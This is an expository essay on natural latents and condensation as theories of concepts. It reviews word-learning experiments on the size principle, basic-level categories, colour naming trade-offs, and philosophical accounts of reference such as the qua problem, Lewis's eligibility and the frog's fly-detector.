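Repeated flips of a coin of unknown bias show how large the excess can be. *Condensation and relevance* (2026), a later post by Demski, identifies the bias as the latent that condensation should find. Suppose every bias is equally likely and we store the bias as one of 32 equal intervals, which takes 5 bits. Answering a question about a single flip then takes about 5.7 bits, against a minimum of 1. A question about 1,000 flips takes only a little over 1 bit more than its minimum of about 726. The model is therefore wasteful only for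 small sets of flips.

The problem is worse in a version of the theory that uses the lengths of bit strings instead of entropies. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. A thousand such bits would compress to about 880 if encoded together. But every separate latent string needs at least one whole bit, so storing them separately saves nothing. We would have to drop the 70% figure or encode the observables in groups, and then we would again have to choose the chunks.

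### How agreement weakens

When scores are imperfect, Eisenstat's general theorem gives a looser form of agreement. Alice's latent, together with those above it, may contain information that Bob has put in neighbouring latents, so we may need a somewhat larger collection of Bob's latents to recover it. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty in terms of how far the two models depart from the conditions for perfect scores.

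*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes cases where this limit is useful. Here a latent only has to be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observables in its scope, rather than from each one alone. In one example, there are many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of rolling two of them. A large number of these sums can be enough to infer every die's bias, although a single sum doesn't reveal the bias of either die.

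How closely Alice's latents match Bob's depends on how much the scopes of the latents within each model differ. If, in both models, every two shared latents have scopes that differ by enough observables, Alice's and Bob's latents match one to one. If this holds only for Alice's model, each of her latents matches a group of Bob's. If it holds for neither, a small number of Bob's latents still approximately determine each of Alice's, and vice versa.

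A random walk illustrates the weakest kind of match. The observables are the positions, at successive times, of a walker who steps left or right at random. Alice stores the position at the halfway time as the latent for the whole walk, then the position midway through each half, and so on. Bob does the same but divides the walk at other times. A few of Bob's stored positions are enough to estimate any one of Alice's, but neither set of dividing times is more correct than the other.

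The levels are distinct only when they differ greatly in size. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the overall shape and others the details of the branches. If the branches are small, we can work out the overall shape from points scattered over the rest of the tree. But if a branch is almost as large as the tree, we can't judge the overall shape without looking at that branch, so the two levels are no longer distinct. The same thing happened with the flipping bits in the previous section when their speeds were too close. Condensation can store several levels, but it doesn't separate levels that aren't distinct in the system itself.

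### Building the hierarchy by subtraction

Eisenstat's theory defines a good model without giving a procedure for finding one, and 36 points already have about 69 billion possible scopes. Ruthenis proposed a procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, though it too would have to consider every set of observables:

1. For each set of observables, find all the information that every member of the set contains.
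2. Remove from it anything that a larger set containing this one also shares.
3. Delete whatever is now empty.

In the example of the four regions of gas, the first step finds P and A for X1 and X2. All four regions share P, so the second step removes it and leaves A. X1 and X3 share only P, so nothing remains for them. The final list is P, A, B and the four private noises, with the same scopes as in the perfect condensation.

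The procedure assumes we can separate information cleanly in this way. Subtraction is also ambiguous, since removing P from (P, A) could leave either A or Bob's comparison bit. Ruthenis deals with this by adding back to each piece everything above it in the hierarchy, and treats the restored variables as the meaningful objects. Eisenstat's theorem compares the same combinations.

Ruthenis also points out that these hierarchies vary in depth. In a toy shop's stock list, a toy car made of building bricks may fall under several nested categories, while an item that is not a toy falls under only one. Because the concepts do not all move up a level together, no single tolerance setting can choose the right level everywhere.

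### A dog and its atoms

The procedure at first ignores information present only in combinations of parts, which Ruthenis calls synergistic information. For example, eight adjacent cells might light up somewhere in a 100 by 100 grid. Knowing the shape they form barely helps us predict whether a particular cell is lit, and looking at one cell barely helps us predict the shape.

To include such information, Ruthenis would calculate a synergistic variable for each set of observables, add these to the observables, and then subtract as before. This counts some information twice. For two independent bits, the added variable records whether they differ, so a system with 2 bits of entropy gets a 3-bit description. Ruthenis regards this as a serious problem and has only a tentative idea for solving it.

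The extra variables help with the earlier problem that no single atom shows that an animal is a dog. A strand of the animal's DNA, the shape of its skull or the sound of its bark can each show that it is a dog, and each depends on the arrangement of many atoms. Ruthenis therefore suggests that "this is a dog" is a natural latent over these features.

The place of "dog" in the hierarchy depends on what the observer already takes for granted, as well as on how we divide the dog into features. If we already know that we are looking at an ordinary animal, each feature, such as the head, can identify a dog on its own. If it might be a statue, the information is synergistic, meaning that we need to check several features together.

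### The observables that agents start with

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on chunks. Condensation largely removes the need for that agreement. Alice may want to compare X1 with X2 while Bob wants to compare the first gas with the second, and they can use the same model for both comparisons.

They must still agree on what counts as a separate observable. Suppose each of Bob's instruments measures one region of each gas, so his two observables are (X1, X3) and (X2, X4). His perfect condensation has only one shared latent, (P, A, B), and no separate entry for the pressure, because both of his observables contain P, A and B.

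Missing observables do less harm. If Alice has studied dogs and cats but Bob has studied only dogs, she may have one latent for what all the animals share and another for what only the dogs share. Bob stores both kinds of facts in one latent. Alice can combine her two latents to match his if she and Bob have divided the dogs in the same way.

Kirchner ran into this dependence with text, using positions in a passage, such as the first word or the second, as observables. In the openings of children's stories, one of a language model's internal features corresponded to "once upon a time there was a" and carried information about all eight positions. With random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to such passages having little in common from one position to the next, and suggests that grammatical units such as noun phrases might make better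 observables.

Demski argues more generally that dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual framework on it. The starting variables need not be raw observations, and Demski prefers to think of them as questions that interest the agents. *Condensation and relevance* adds that agents need to agree only that these variables exist, not on every question about them. Agents can easily meet this requirement for the readings of scientific instruments, but less easily for the features that make something a dog.

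Some concepts may have no fixed observables. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, Ruthenis (2025) gives the example of a glider in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. A latent's scope is a fixed set of cells, but the glider keeps moving to new ones. Similarly, a dog's body gains and loses biological cells, and no list of body parts fits every dog. Ruthenis proposes replacing fixed structures with probabilities over possible structures, so that "dog" makes four legs very likely and three legs possible, but hasn't yet turned this into a formal method.

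Suppose Alice and Bob do share the four regions as observables, and each has a perfect condensation of them. Alice uses a new word for something the regions share. It could mean P, (P, A), (P, B) or (P, A, B), the same four candidates that came from splitting the regions into two chunks. Alice could explain precisely which one she means by stating its scope, but ordinary speakers rarely do that. More often, they point to an example, such as a particular Dalmatian, and the latents for that dog, for Dalmatians, for dogs and for animals all apply to it.

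## How do people learn which level a word names?

Children can usually learn a word from between one and five examples, and Wentworth takes this as evidence that they choose its meaning from a short list. He argues from the number of alternatives. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. The question "does this show a dog?" has a yes-or-no answer for each image, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to assign the answers. Each labelled image supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner who began with no preference among these possibilities would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled images to single one out.

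Wentworth thinks people rule out most of a word's possible meanings before they hear it, by noticing patterns that other people notice too. You and I have seen different dogs but still understand each other, so he argues that a candidate meaning for "dog" should be something people can estimate from any typical sample of dogs. If each candidate must also be as informative as possible, the candidates will be natural latents wherever natural latents exist.

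This argument shows that the list must be short, but it does not explain how learners choose between nested entries. If a speaker points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", and hearing more Dalmatians called "feps" will not rule out any of these meanings.

### One example or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested how people learn which level a word names. They taught 22 students made-up words for animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students saw photographs of one or three examples of a word such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. When the example was a Dalmatian, the 24 pictures included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals and 16 vegetables and vehicles.

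In a version for 36 three- and four-year-olds, the experimenter held up toys and asked whether each one was a fep. The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians. The table gives the percentage of other dogs and other animals that each group accepted, averaged with the matching results for vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples of the new word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
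|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian (or terrier) | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three Dalmatians (or terriers) | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

After seeing one Dalmatian, adults usually took the word to mean "dog". After seeing three, most took it to mean "Dalmatian", although the two extra examples fit both meanings. Hearing the word more often can't by itself explain the change, because in the children's version the experimenter named the single toy three times, so the children heard the word equally often whether they saw one example or three.

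### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the change as a reaction to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", and the speaker chose examples at random from all dogs, it would be surprising to get three Dalmatians in a row. If "fep" meant "Dalmatian", it would be certain. For n examples that all belong to a category, the probability of choosing exactly those examples is:

P(examples | category) = (1 / size of the category)ⁿ

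If any example falls outside a category, the probability of the examples under that meaning is zero. Among the categories that contain every example, the size principle favours the smallest, and does so more strongly with each new example. The learner multiplies the probability of the examples under each meaning by a prior weight, which is how plausible that meaning was beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

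Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, and the prior weights are 0.05 for "Dalmatian", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.05 for "animal".

| Examples | "Dalmatian" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One Dalmatian | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.004 |
| Two Dalmatians | 0.85 | 0.15 | less than 0.001 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.98 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| Three different dogs | 0 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |

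Each Dalmatian is ten times as likely under "Dalmatian" as under "dog", which is about 3.3 bits of evidence. The prior weights favour "dog" by 18 to 1, or about 4.2 bits, so it takes two Dalmatians to outweigh them. In Wentworth's counting argument, a label gives at most one bit, because the image is already given and only the answer is informative. Here, the speaker's choice of what to point at is informative too.

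The size principle only works with a short list of candidate meanings. If every possible set of objects were equally plausible beforehand, the smallest set that fits three Dalmatians would contain only those three animals, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new.

How we measure size also matters. Real Dalmatians make up much less than a tenth of all dogs. If only one dog in a thousand were a Dalmatian, the same prior weights would make "Dalmatian" 98% likely after a single example, which is not how adults respond. Xu and Tenenbaum based size on the adults' ratings of how similar pairs of pictures were, not on counts of animals. They grouped the pictures into a tree of nested clusters and treated a cluster as larger the more its members differed from one another. Size in their model therefore depends on both the objects and how people perceive them.

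### Where the prior weights come from

Xu and Tenenbaum also used the tree of similarities to set the prior weights, giving a cluster more weight the more clearly it stood apart from the larger cluster containing it. Dogs, for instance, got a weight of 0.131, while a smaller cluster of dogs with a lot of white on them got 0.023.

With these weights, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' average choices, but the model extended words to other dogs too rarely after one Dalmatian example. When Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the weights of "dog", "pepper" and "truck" by ten, the correlation rose to 0.99. The same change did not improve the fit to the children's results, where the correlation was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with it.

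In the toy example, the prior weight of "dog" would have to be about 32 times that of "Dalmatian" to match adults, who accepted 76% of other dogs after one example. To match children, who accepted 40%, it would have to be only about seven times as large.

Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the adults' extra preference is a convention learned from years of hearing words. Most names for kinds of thing are narrower than "dog", because there are so many breeds and varieties to name, but people use the middle-level names much more often. The correlations compare only a dozen averages for each group, so they are modest evidence for this account, but they suggest that part of the preference for "dog" comes from perceived similarity and the rest from experience with language.

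### When the coincidence stops working

Later experiments cast doubt on the size principle. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, first repeated the original test with adults and got a similar result. People accepted 48% of other dogs after seeing one Dalmatian and 11% after seeing three. But when the three Dalmatians appeared one at a time, for a second each, as a child might meet them, the effect reversed, and people accepted 31% of other dogs after one Dalmatian and 53% after three.

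Spencer and colleagues also showed people six Dalmatians in sequence. In the toy example, the size principle would then favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by about 55,000 to 1. People still applied the word to 52% of other dogs. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the original effect depends on seeing the examples side by side, which makes it easy to notice small features they share.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the reversal to the order of the tests rather than the timing of the examples. They ran 12 online experiments, with 600 people in total, that varied both. When people saw the single Dalmatian before the set of three, the three examples strongly narrowed the meaning, whether they appeared together or in sequence. When people saw the set of three first, the difference between one example and three disappeared or slightly reversed.

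In their sequential tests, Spencer and colleagues had put the three-example test before the one-example test. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth example, even if it comes with a new word. These people would then already favour the narrow meaning in what was supposed to be the one-example test.

Order is only part of the explanation, however. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the tests each person took first. People inferred narrower meanings from three examples than from one, and from examples shown together than from examples shown in sequence. Neither effect depended on the other. The size principle explains the effect of number but not the effect of timing.

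Caplan proposes a model in which the learner builds one meaning instead of comparing a list of them. The learner builds it from the features of the first thing the word names, giving more weight to striking features. If several Dalmatians appear together, the weights of their shared features add up, so even a minor feature such as spots can become part of the meaning. If they appear one at a time, the learner forms a meaning from the first and keeps it as long as the later ones fit. A learner who starts with "dog" therefore never narrows it, because every Dalmatian is a dog.

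Caplan fitted this model to three of the seven conditions in Spencer and colleagues' data, and its predictions for all seven were then within about five percentage points of the results on average. But the model explains the preference for "dog" only by assuming that the features of dogs in general are more striking than those of Dalmatians. It also has trouble explaining why, in Caplan's own reanalysis, three examples narrowed the meaning even when people saw them in sequence.

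### Who chooses the examples, and which words compete

The coincidence of seeing three Dalmatians is evidence that a word has a narrow meaning only if someone who knows the word chose the examples. If learners pick three Dalmatians themselves and then hear that all three are feps, the coincidence reflects their own choice and doesn't show that "fep" is limited to Dalmatians. In five experiments, Lewis and Frank (*Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*) confirmed Xu and Tenenbaum's finding that people generalize more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher provides the examples, though the effect was smaller than in the original study.

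In everyday life, examples are also spread over different scenes. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, had adults learn words this way and found little sign of the size principle. People who met a word three times, each time with a Dalmatian, still preferred the meaning "dog", and increasing the number of Dalmatians to five made no difference.

Contrast between words can teach a narrow meaning when extra examples don't. In *Spotting Dalmatians*, Wang and Trueswell (2019) found that children learned the meaning "Dalmatian" only when the words they were learning contrasted at that level. Otherwise they strongly preferred the meaning "dog", even if the word had only been paired with Dalmatians. In a second experiment, some children learned the narrow meaning when given the hint "It's a kind of dog."

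If a learner hears one new word paired with Dalmatians and another with poodles, they can see that the speaker sorts dogs by breed. They can't tell this from a single word paired with Dalmatians. The words people already know may therefore help as much as the examples do in showing which level a new word names.

### The basic level and what experts see

In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and colleagues named the middle level of a category hierarchy the basic level. They asked people to list what the members of various categories have in common. People listed few features for broad categories such as furniture, many for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. When people named pictures freely, they almost always used basic-level words.

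Several formulas try to capture what is special about this level. Category utility, which Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed in 1985, measures how much better one can guess a thing's features after learning its category:

utility of category c = P(c) · Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²], summed over all features f

Each square is the chance of correctly guessing that a feature is present, for someone who guesses it as often as it occurs. Narrow categories tend to have a higher sum than broad ones because their members share more features, but a lower P(c) because they apply less often.

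For example, suppose 20 of 40 pictures show animals. Ten of the animals are dogs, and five of the dogs are Dalmatians. A novice knows two features that all the animals have and nothing else has, six such features for dogs, and one for Dalmatians. An expert knows 14 for Dalmatians.

| Category | Utility for the novice | Utility for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| dog | 1.84 | 2.60 |
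| Dalmatian | 1.01 | 2.61 |

"Dog" is the most useful category for the novice, but "Dalmatian" is slightly more useful than "dog" for the expert. The result also depends on how often people encounter each category. If only one of the 40 pictures showed a Dalmatian, "dog" would be the most useful category for both. Category utility can therefore pick out one level from a nested set, which the definition of a natural latent can't do, but only after we specify which features a person knows and how often each category comes up.

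James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found this kind of shift in 1991 by comparing experts on dogs with experts on birds. In their own field, the experts listed as many additional features for narrow categories as for basic ones, used narrow names as often as basic ones, and recognized narrow categories just as quickly. Outside that field, they behaved like anyone else. Since dog experts and bird experts live among the same animals, the difference must come from what they have learned.

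*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) tested a prediction of Xu and Tenenbaum's model that, after several narrow examples, children who know more about a category should generalize more narrowly. The more knowledgeable children instead generalized more broadly. One possible explanation is that they had learned how often adults use basic-level words before they had learned when to use other words.

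A preference for the basic level speeds up the learning of words like "dog", but learners have to set it aside for other words. Choe and Papafragou (2025) discuss this problem for broad nouns such as "animal", which young children find difficult. The children in Xu and Tenenbaum's study also had some trouble at this level. After seeing three different animals, they accepted only 62% of the other animals, while adults accepted 87%.

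### Colour words in different languages

Languages differ in how finely they divide the same range of experience. Some have only a few basic colour words, while English has about eleven. If only one level of detail were natural for people, we would expect less variation.

In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed that colour vocabularies balance complexity against accuracy. Complexity is the number of bits a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is the number of bits it gives the listener about the actual colour. Finer distinctions usually increase both, so greater accuracy usually requires a more complex vocabulary.

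As an example of how the balance works, suppose eight equally common hues are arranged in a circle. Speakers perceive the actual hue half the time and one of the two hues next to it the rest of the time.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, each for four neighbouring hues | 1 | 0.59 |
| Four words, each for two neighbouring hues | 2 | 1.19 |
| Four words, each for two opposite hues | 2 | 0.50 |
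| Eight words, one for each hue | 3 | 1.50 |

The vocabulary whose words join opposite hues is wasteful because it is both more complex and less accurate than the two-word vocabulary. None of the other three vocabularies is better than another on both measures. Going from four words to eight adds one bit of complexity and about 0.31 bits of accuracy. This is worthwhile only if we value a bit of accuracy at more than about 3.2 bits of complexity, and the hues don't determine how much we value it.

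Zaslavsky and colleagues did the corresponding calculation for English and for 110 languages from the World Color Survey, which recorded how people in non-industrial societies name a standard set of colours. They found that all these languages lie close to the best possible trade-off, but at different points along it. Small changes in one number, the value placed on accuracy, accounted for much of the variation between languages.

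This result supports part of Wentworth's account. Languages use only a small fraction of the possible ways to divide up the colours, and how people see largely predicts which ones they use. But communities with the same eyes and the same light still settle on different levels of detail.

The experiments on nouns also suggest that people share the same candidate meanings, then choose a level based on the examples they come across, what they know about the subject and how those around them talk.

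### "Hot" and other coarse words

Colour words also show that a word need not name a whole natural latent. Any patch of a bicycle's frame may reveal the exact shade of its paint, but "red" covers many shades. Temperature words likewise cover ranges of a gas's temperature. In the simplified gas with eight possible temperatures, a vocabulary of four words, each covering two neighbouring temperatures, would carry two of the three bits. "Above 50°C" carries only one bit, so it is a redund but not a mediator.

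The word "hot" is a problem for the suggestion that candidate meanings should be as informative as possible. Someone who calls a bath hot leaves out information that speaker and listener could both get by putting a hand in the water. The word is still useful, because the listener may only need to know whether to wait before getting in.

A coarse word also leaves the learner more to work out. Wright and Purver's *The Geography of Temperature Space* describes how English words divide the temperature scale. "Cold" and "hot" lie towards the ends, with "cool", "mild" and "warm" between them, but the ranges overlap, so people can call some temperatures either warm or hot. The boundaries also depend on what is being described. A warm winter is usually colder than a warm summer, and a cold meal is usually warmer than a cold drink. So a learner who understands temperature must still learn different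 cut-offs for baths, soup, weather and stars.

Comparisons avoid much of this difficulty. Wright and Purver point out that whether one thing is hotter than another depends only on the order of their temperatures, although it sounds odd to call one block of ice "hotter" than another. Two people who disagree about whether a bath is hot can still agree that it is hotter than yesterday's. With enough comparisons, they could rank any number of baths, which recovers much of the detail that "hot" omits.

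Wentworth could reply that "hot" is a natural latent, but over different observables. In the earlier example of a mirror fogging up and skin getting goose pimples at the same temperature, the natural latent was a single bit. People's reactions to heat may share a similar bit, if most people take off their coats and open the windows at about the same temperature. On this view, "hot" would name what those reactions have in common, rather than a coarse function of what the regions of the air share. The two readings would agree on most days, so people's use of the word would rarely show which was right.

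## What makes a concept refer to one level rather than another?

Someone who hears three Dalmatians called "fep" may reasonably conclude that the word means "Dalmatian", but they are wrong if the speaker meant "dog". Experiments on word learning show how people reach such conclusions. Whether a conclusion is correct, and why, is a question for the theory of reference, the branch of philosophy that studies how words and thoughts come to be about particular things.

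Even if learners are right when they mean the same thing by a word as the speaker, something must also make the speaker's own word mean "dog" and not "Dalmatian". Wentworth and Lorell leave this open because they assume that agents can agree on how to divide up the observables.

Philosophers usually ask which kind of thing a word names, rather than which latent. The two questions are closely related, because the kind determines which samples we compare, and the natural latent depends on those samples.

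### Pointing at a tiger

A traditional answer is that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, review two objections, ignorance and error. Many people once believed the bubonic plague was a divine punishment, and nobody knew that bacteria caused it. If a person's description had determined what "plague" referred to, people with different theories would have been talking about different things and could not have disagreed about the plague's cause.

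A theory that identifies concepts with natural latents must also allow people to have a concept without fully knowing what it refers to. Wentworth and Lorell therefore describe the ideal concept of dogs as "a mental pointer" to what dogs have in common, rather than full knowledge of it.

Causal theories of reference, which grew out of work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain how such a pointer could work without a correct description. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) summarises the idea. Someone fixes the reference of "tiger" by applying the word to actual tigers, and others probably reinforce it later in the same way. Everyone else borrows the reference from earlier speakers. The word would refer to tigers even if everything we believed about them were false.

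Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who developed a theory of this sort, gave a classic statement of its best-known difficulty, the qua problem (from the Latin word for "as"). Someone who points at a tiger and says "I name that kind of thing 'tiger'" is also pointing at a member of the cat family and at an animal. The pointing alone doesn't settle whether the speaker is naming the creature as a tiger, as a cat or as an animal.

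Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, explains that Devitt and Sterelny accept that "tiger" means tigers. But people can also name broader kinds by pointing, so Devitt and Sterelny think something must explain why a term names one kind rather than another. Devitt later suggested that this problem belongs more to psychology than to philosophy. Psychologists may well explain why a speaker who points at a tiger is thinking of tigers, but we would still need to know what makes the thought about tigers rather than cats in general.

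The same problem arises for the two connected gases. Region X1 contains the pressure P and the first gas's temperature A. If Alice points at X1 and introduces a word for what it shares with other regions, the word could mean P or the pair (P, A), depending on which regions she has in mind.

### Descriptions, intentions and corrections

A common reply combines pointing with a description. A speaker who says "I name that animal species 'tiger'" rules out the cat family, animals in general and the tiger's stripes. The description can be short, so it requires little knowledge of tigers. For natural latents, the description would only need to identify the chunks. Alice could say that her word means whatever the two gases share, which picks out the pressure even if she doesn't know what pressure is.

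Reinikainen objects that "animal species" must also have got its reference somehow. If every word needs a description to fix its level, the words in the description need descriptions of their own, and the process never starts. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", so they are unlikely to rely on the broader word to understand the narrower one. Alice's description has the same weakness, because it works only if she already thinks of each gas as a unit.

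A false description would also leave a word referring to nothing. Kripke imagined discovering that cats are really demons. He was inclined to say that cats would have turned out not to be animals. But if "cat" meant "that species of animal", we would have to say that there were no cats.

If a speaker instead simply intends to name tigers, without describing them, her intention is already about tigers, so it assumes what we wanted to explain. An intention to go on using the word "in the same way" is too weak to settle what the word refers to. Kripke, developing an idea of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, pointed out that any future use of a word resembles its past uses in some respect. If Alice has applied a word only to Dalmatians, she would be going on in the same way whether she applied it to a poodle because it is another dog or refused to because it is not another Dalmatian.

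A history of corrected use is more informative. Devitt held that speakers connect a word to the world many times, through many different things. If people apply "dog" to poodles and terriers, the word can't mean "Dalmatian", and if they correct children who call cats dogs, it can't mean "animal". What people don't say can also be evidence. If they see poodles every day and never call one a fep, "fep" probably doesn't mean "dog".

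However, these corrections settle only which animals a word applies to, and two latents can correspond to the same set of animals. Speakers who think of dogs in terms of what every breed has in common call exactly the same animals dogs as speakers who think of the statistics of the whole dog population. To distinguish these speakers, we would have to see how they correct general statements. If someone mentions the average weight of dogs, a listener who has only the common features in mind should object that weight depends on the breed. Ordinary speakers rarely insist on either reading, so their past use of the word may not determine which latent it names.

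### The property that explains the most

Reinikainen's reply relies only on causes. Some properties of a cat explain many of its others. Its genes and ancestry explain why it has whiskers, why it hunts and why these traits occur together, but having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat. Reinikainen calls being a cat "super-explanatory", a term he takes from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau.

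On this account, a word refers to the property that explains the vast majority of what the speaker perceives when naming something. Being a mammal explains some of a cat's visible features, but being a cat explains nearly all of them, so "cat" refers to cats rather than to mammals. For a word to name animals in general, a speaker would have to apply it to several species. Being an animal could then explain most of what the speaker perceived in all of them.

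For latents, the equivalent rule would choose the one that explains the most of what the speaker observed. This works when we compare cats with mammals, but it works less well for more specific categories. Being a Dalmatian explains everything that being a dog explains, and the spots as well. By this rule, someone who points at a Dalmatian and says a new word must be naming Dalmatians, although most adults would take the word to mean "dog". The rule would even favor the genome of this particular dog over its breed, because the genome explains still more.

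We could relax the rule so that a property need only explain the vast majority of what the speaker sees. Being a dog and being a Dalmatian might then both qualify. Reinikainen leaves open what would fix the reference in such a case, though he thinks only one property qualifies for each of many kinds.

### Lewis on what words are fit to mean

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) looked for a constraint on reference in the things that words refer to. He was responding to Putnam's argument that if the only requirement on reference is that what we say comes out true, then almost any consistent theory is true, provided the world contains enough things. We can always assign things to words in a way that makes the theory true. This goes further than Quine's exchange of "electron" and "molecule", because it lets us reinterpret every word at once. Adding a theory of how reference works doesn't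 help, since we can reinterpret the words of that theory too.

Lewis concluded that some constraint on reference must hold whether or not anyone states it. He proposed that most collections are too miscellaneous to be good candidates for what a word means, and that the most eligible candidates are collections whose members are objectively alike.

Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis ranks four classes from most to least eligible: silver things, metal things, green things, and "grue" things. (A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.) For Lewis, the most eligible properties are fundamental physical ones such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones.

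The correct interpretation of a language is then the one that best balances eligibility against fit with what speakers say. A speaker can still refer to grue things, as Lewis did, but only by using a word in a way that rules out the more eligible candidates.

Lewis's ordering can choose between nested categories, such as silver things and metal things. If a word's use fitted both equally well, the word would mean "silver". The ordering is much harder to apply to Dalmatians, dogs and animals, because a definition of any of these in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long, and nobody knows which would be the shortest. Lewis was unsure how much ambiguity would remain. Quine had asked what makes a word refer to rabbits, and not to parts of rabbits or brief stages of their lives. Lewis thought these alternatives were at most a little less eligible than rabbits.

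Philosophers disagree about both the proposal and what Lewis meant by it. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* argues against the usual interpretation, that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Lewis said it would be better to start with the content of thoughts and then move to language. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to believe versions in which the world fixes reference largely independently of how people think.

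### When several natural latents fit

Being a natural latent could play much of the role that eligibility plays for Lewis. Whether a variable is natural over given chunks depends on how the chunks are related, not on what a speaker says about it. We can also test whether a variable is natural without defining it in terms of fundamental physics. Naturalness comes in degrees, as Lewis wanted, because the errors in mediation and redundancy can be larger or smaller.

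This would also help explain why some words refer to nothing. Reinikainen argues that "witch" is such a word because the people accused of witchcraft had no underlying nature in common. Two large samples of these people would share some information, such as the proportion who were women, but that information would be about who got accused, not about any power to work magic.

However, each nested candidate is natural over its own chunking. For example, P is natural over the two whole gases, and (P, A) is natural over two regions of the first gas. If a word's past use fits both candidates equally well, they tie on fit and naturality, so Lewis's balance can't choose between them, however we weight fit against naturality.

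We would have to rank the chunkings themselves to break the tie. The conditions for naturality don't include a ranking, and observers with different aims would have reason to choose different chunkings.

Such ties should be rare for an old word like "dog", at least when the alternatives are "Dalmatian" and "animal", because people have applied it to many breeds but not to the many other kinds of animal. They should be common for a new word that a speaker has used only a few times.

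### The frog and the fly

A parallel debate concerns animals that have no words. A frog shoots out its tongue when a small, dark object moves across its field of view. Such objects are often flies, which are food for frogs. Some state inside the frog links the sight to the tongue movement, and philosophers disagree about whether this state means "small dark moving thing", "fly" or "food".

Accounts based on biological function appeal to natural selection and say, roughly, that the state means whatever had to be present for the state to help the frog's ancestors survive. This excludes airgun pellets, which can trigger the tongue but don't feed the frog. It doesn't decide between the other three candidates, because those ancestors got food by catching flies, and caught flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things.

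The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why Ruth Millikan chooses "food" as the content of the frog's state. On her account, the mechanism that responds to the state has the function of feeding the frog, and it can do this in the usual way only if food is present when the state occurs.

Critics reply that an infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors either, nor would a fly with a hungry crow nearby. The state should therefore mean something absurdly specific, such as "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of indicating them. *How Frogs See the World* objects instead that "food" fits poorly with the best scientific explanations of how frogs behave. It argues that the content should be that something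 is small, dark and moving, not that it is food.

Karen Neander instead argues that the frog's state represents "small dark moving thing". When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is working as evolution designed it to, so she finds it strange to call this an error. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that her approach faces the opposite difficulty. The pattern of light on the frog's retina is an even more direct cause of the state, but it is implausible that the state represents the retina. Neander has proposed a solution, which many critics reject.

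Bergman describes an analysis by Manolo Martínez in which a more demanding meaning makes a frog's state true less often but more valuable to the frog when it is true. Suppose the frog snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things, of which 80 are flies, and 72 of those are nourishing.

| Meaning of the state | How often it is true | Meals per true state |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 100% | 0.72 |
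| Fly | 80% | 0.90 |
| Nourishing fly | 72% | 1.00 |

In each row, the two figures multiply to 0.72, because the frog gets the same 72 meals whatever the state means. Multiplying the two advantages therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three meanings.

Natural latents do not settle the matter either. Suppose one chunk is what the frog sees and the other is whether it gets a meal. What the frog sees shows that something small and dark is moving, but not whether the thing is nourishing. Getting no meal doesn't show whether there was anything to snap at. The chunks are related, but they have no exact natural latent, just like the mirror and the skin that react at different temperatures.

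Fred Dretske thought that learning might make meanings more definite. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. The magnets' function could be to indicate either low oxygen or magnetic north. But suppose a creature could learn any number of new ways to detect low oxygen. No fixed list of cues would then cover everything that might trigger the same inner state, but all the cues would have low oxygen in common. In terms of latents, each new cue would be another chunk from which the creature could infer the same variable.

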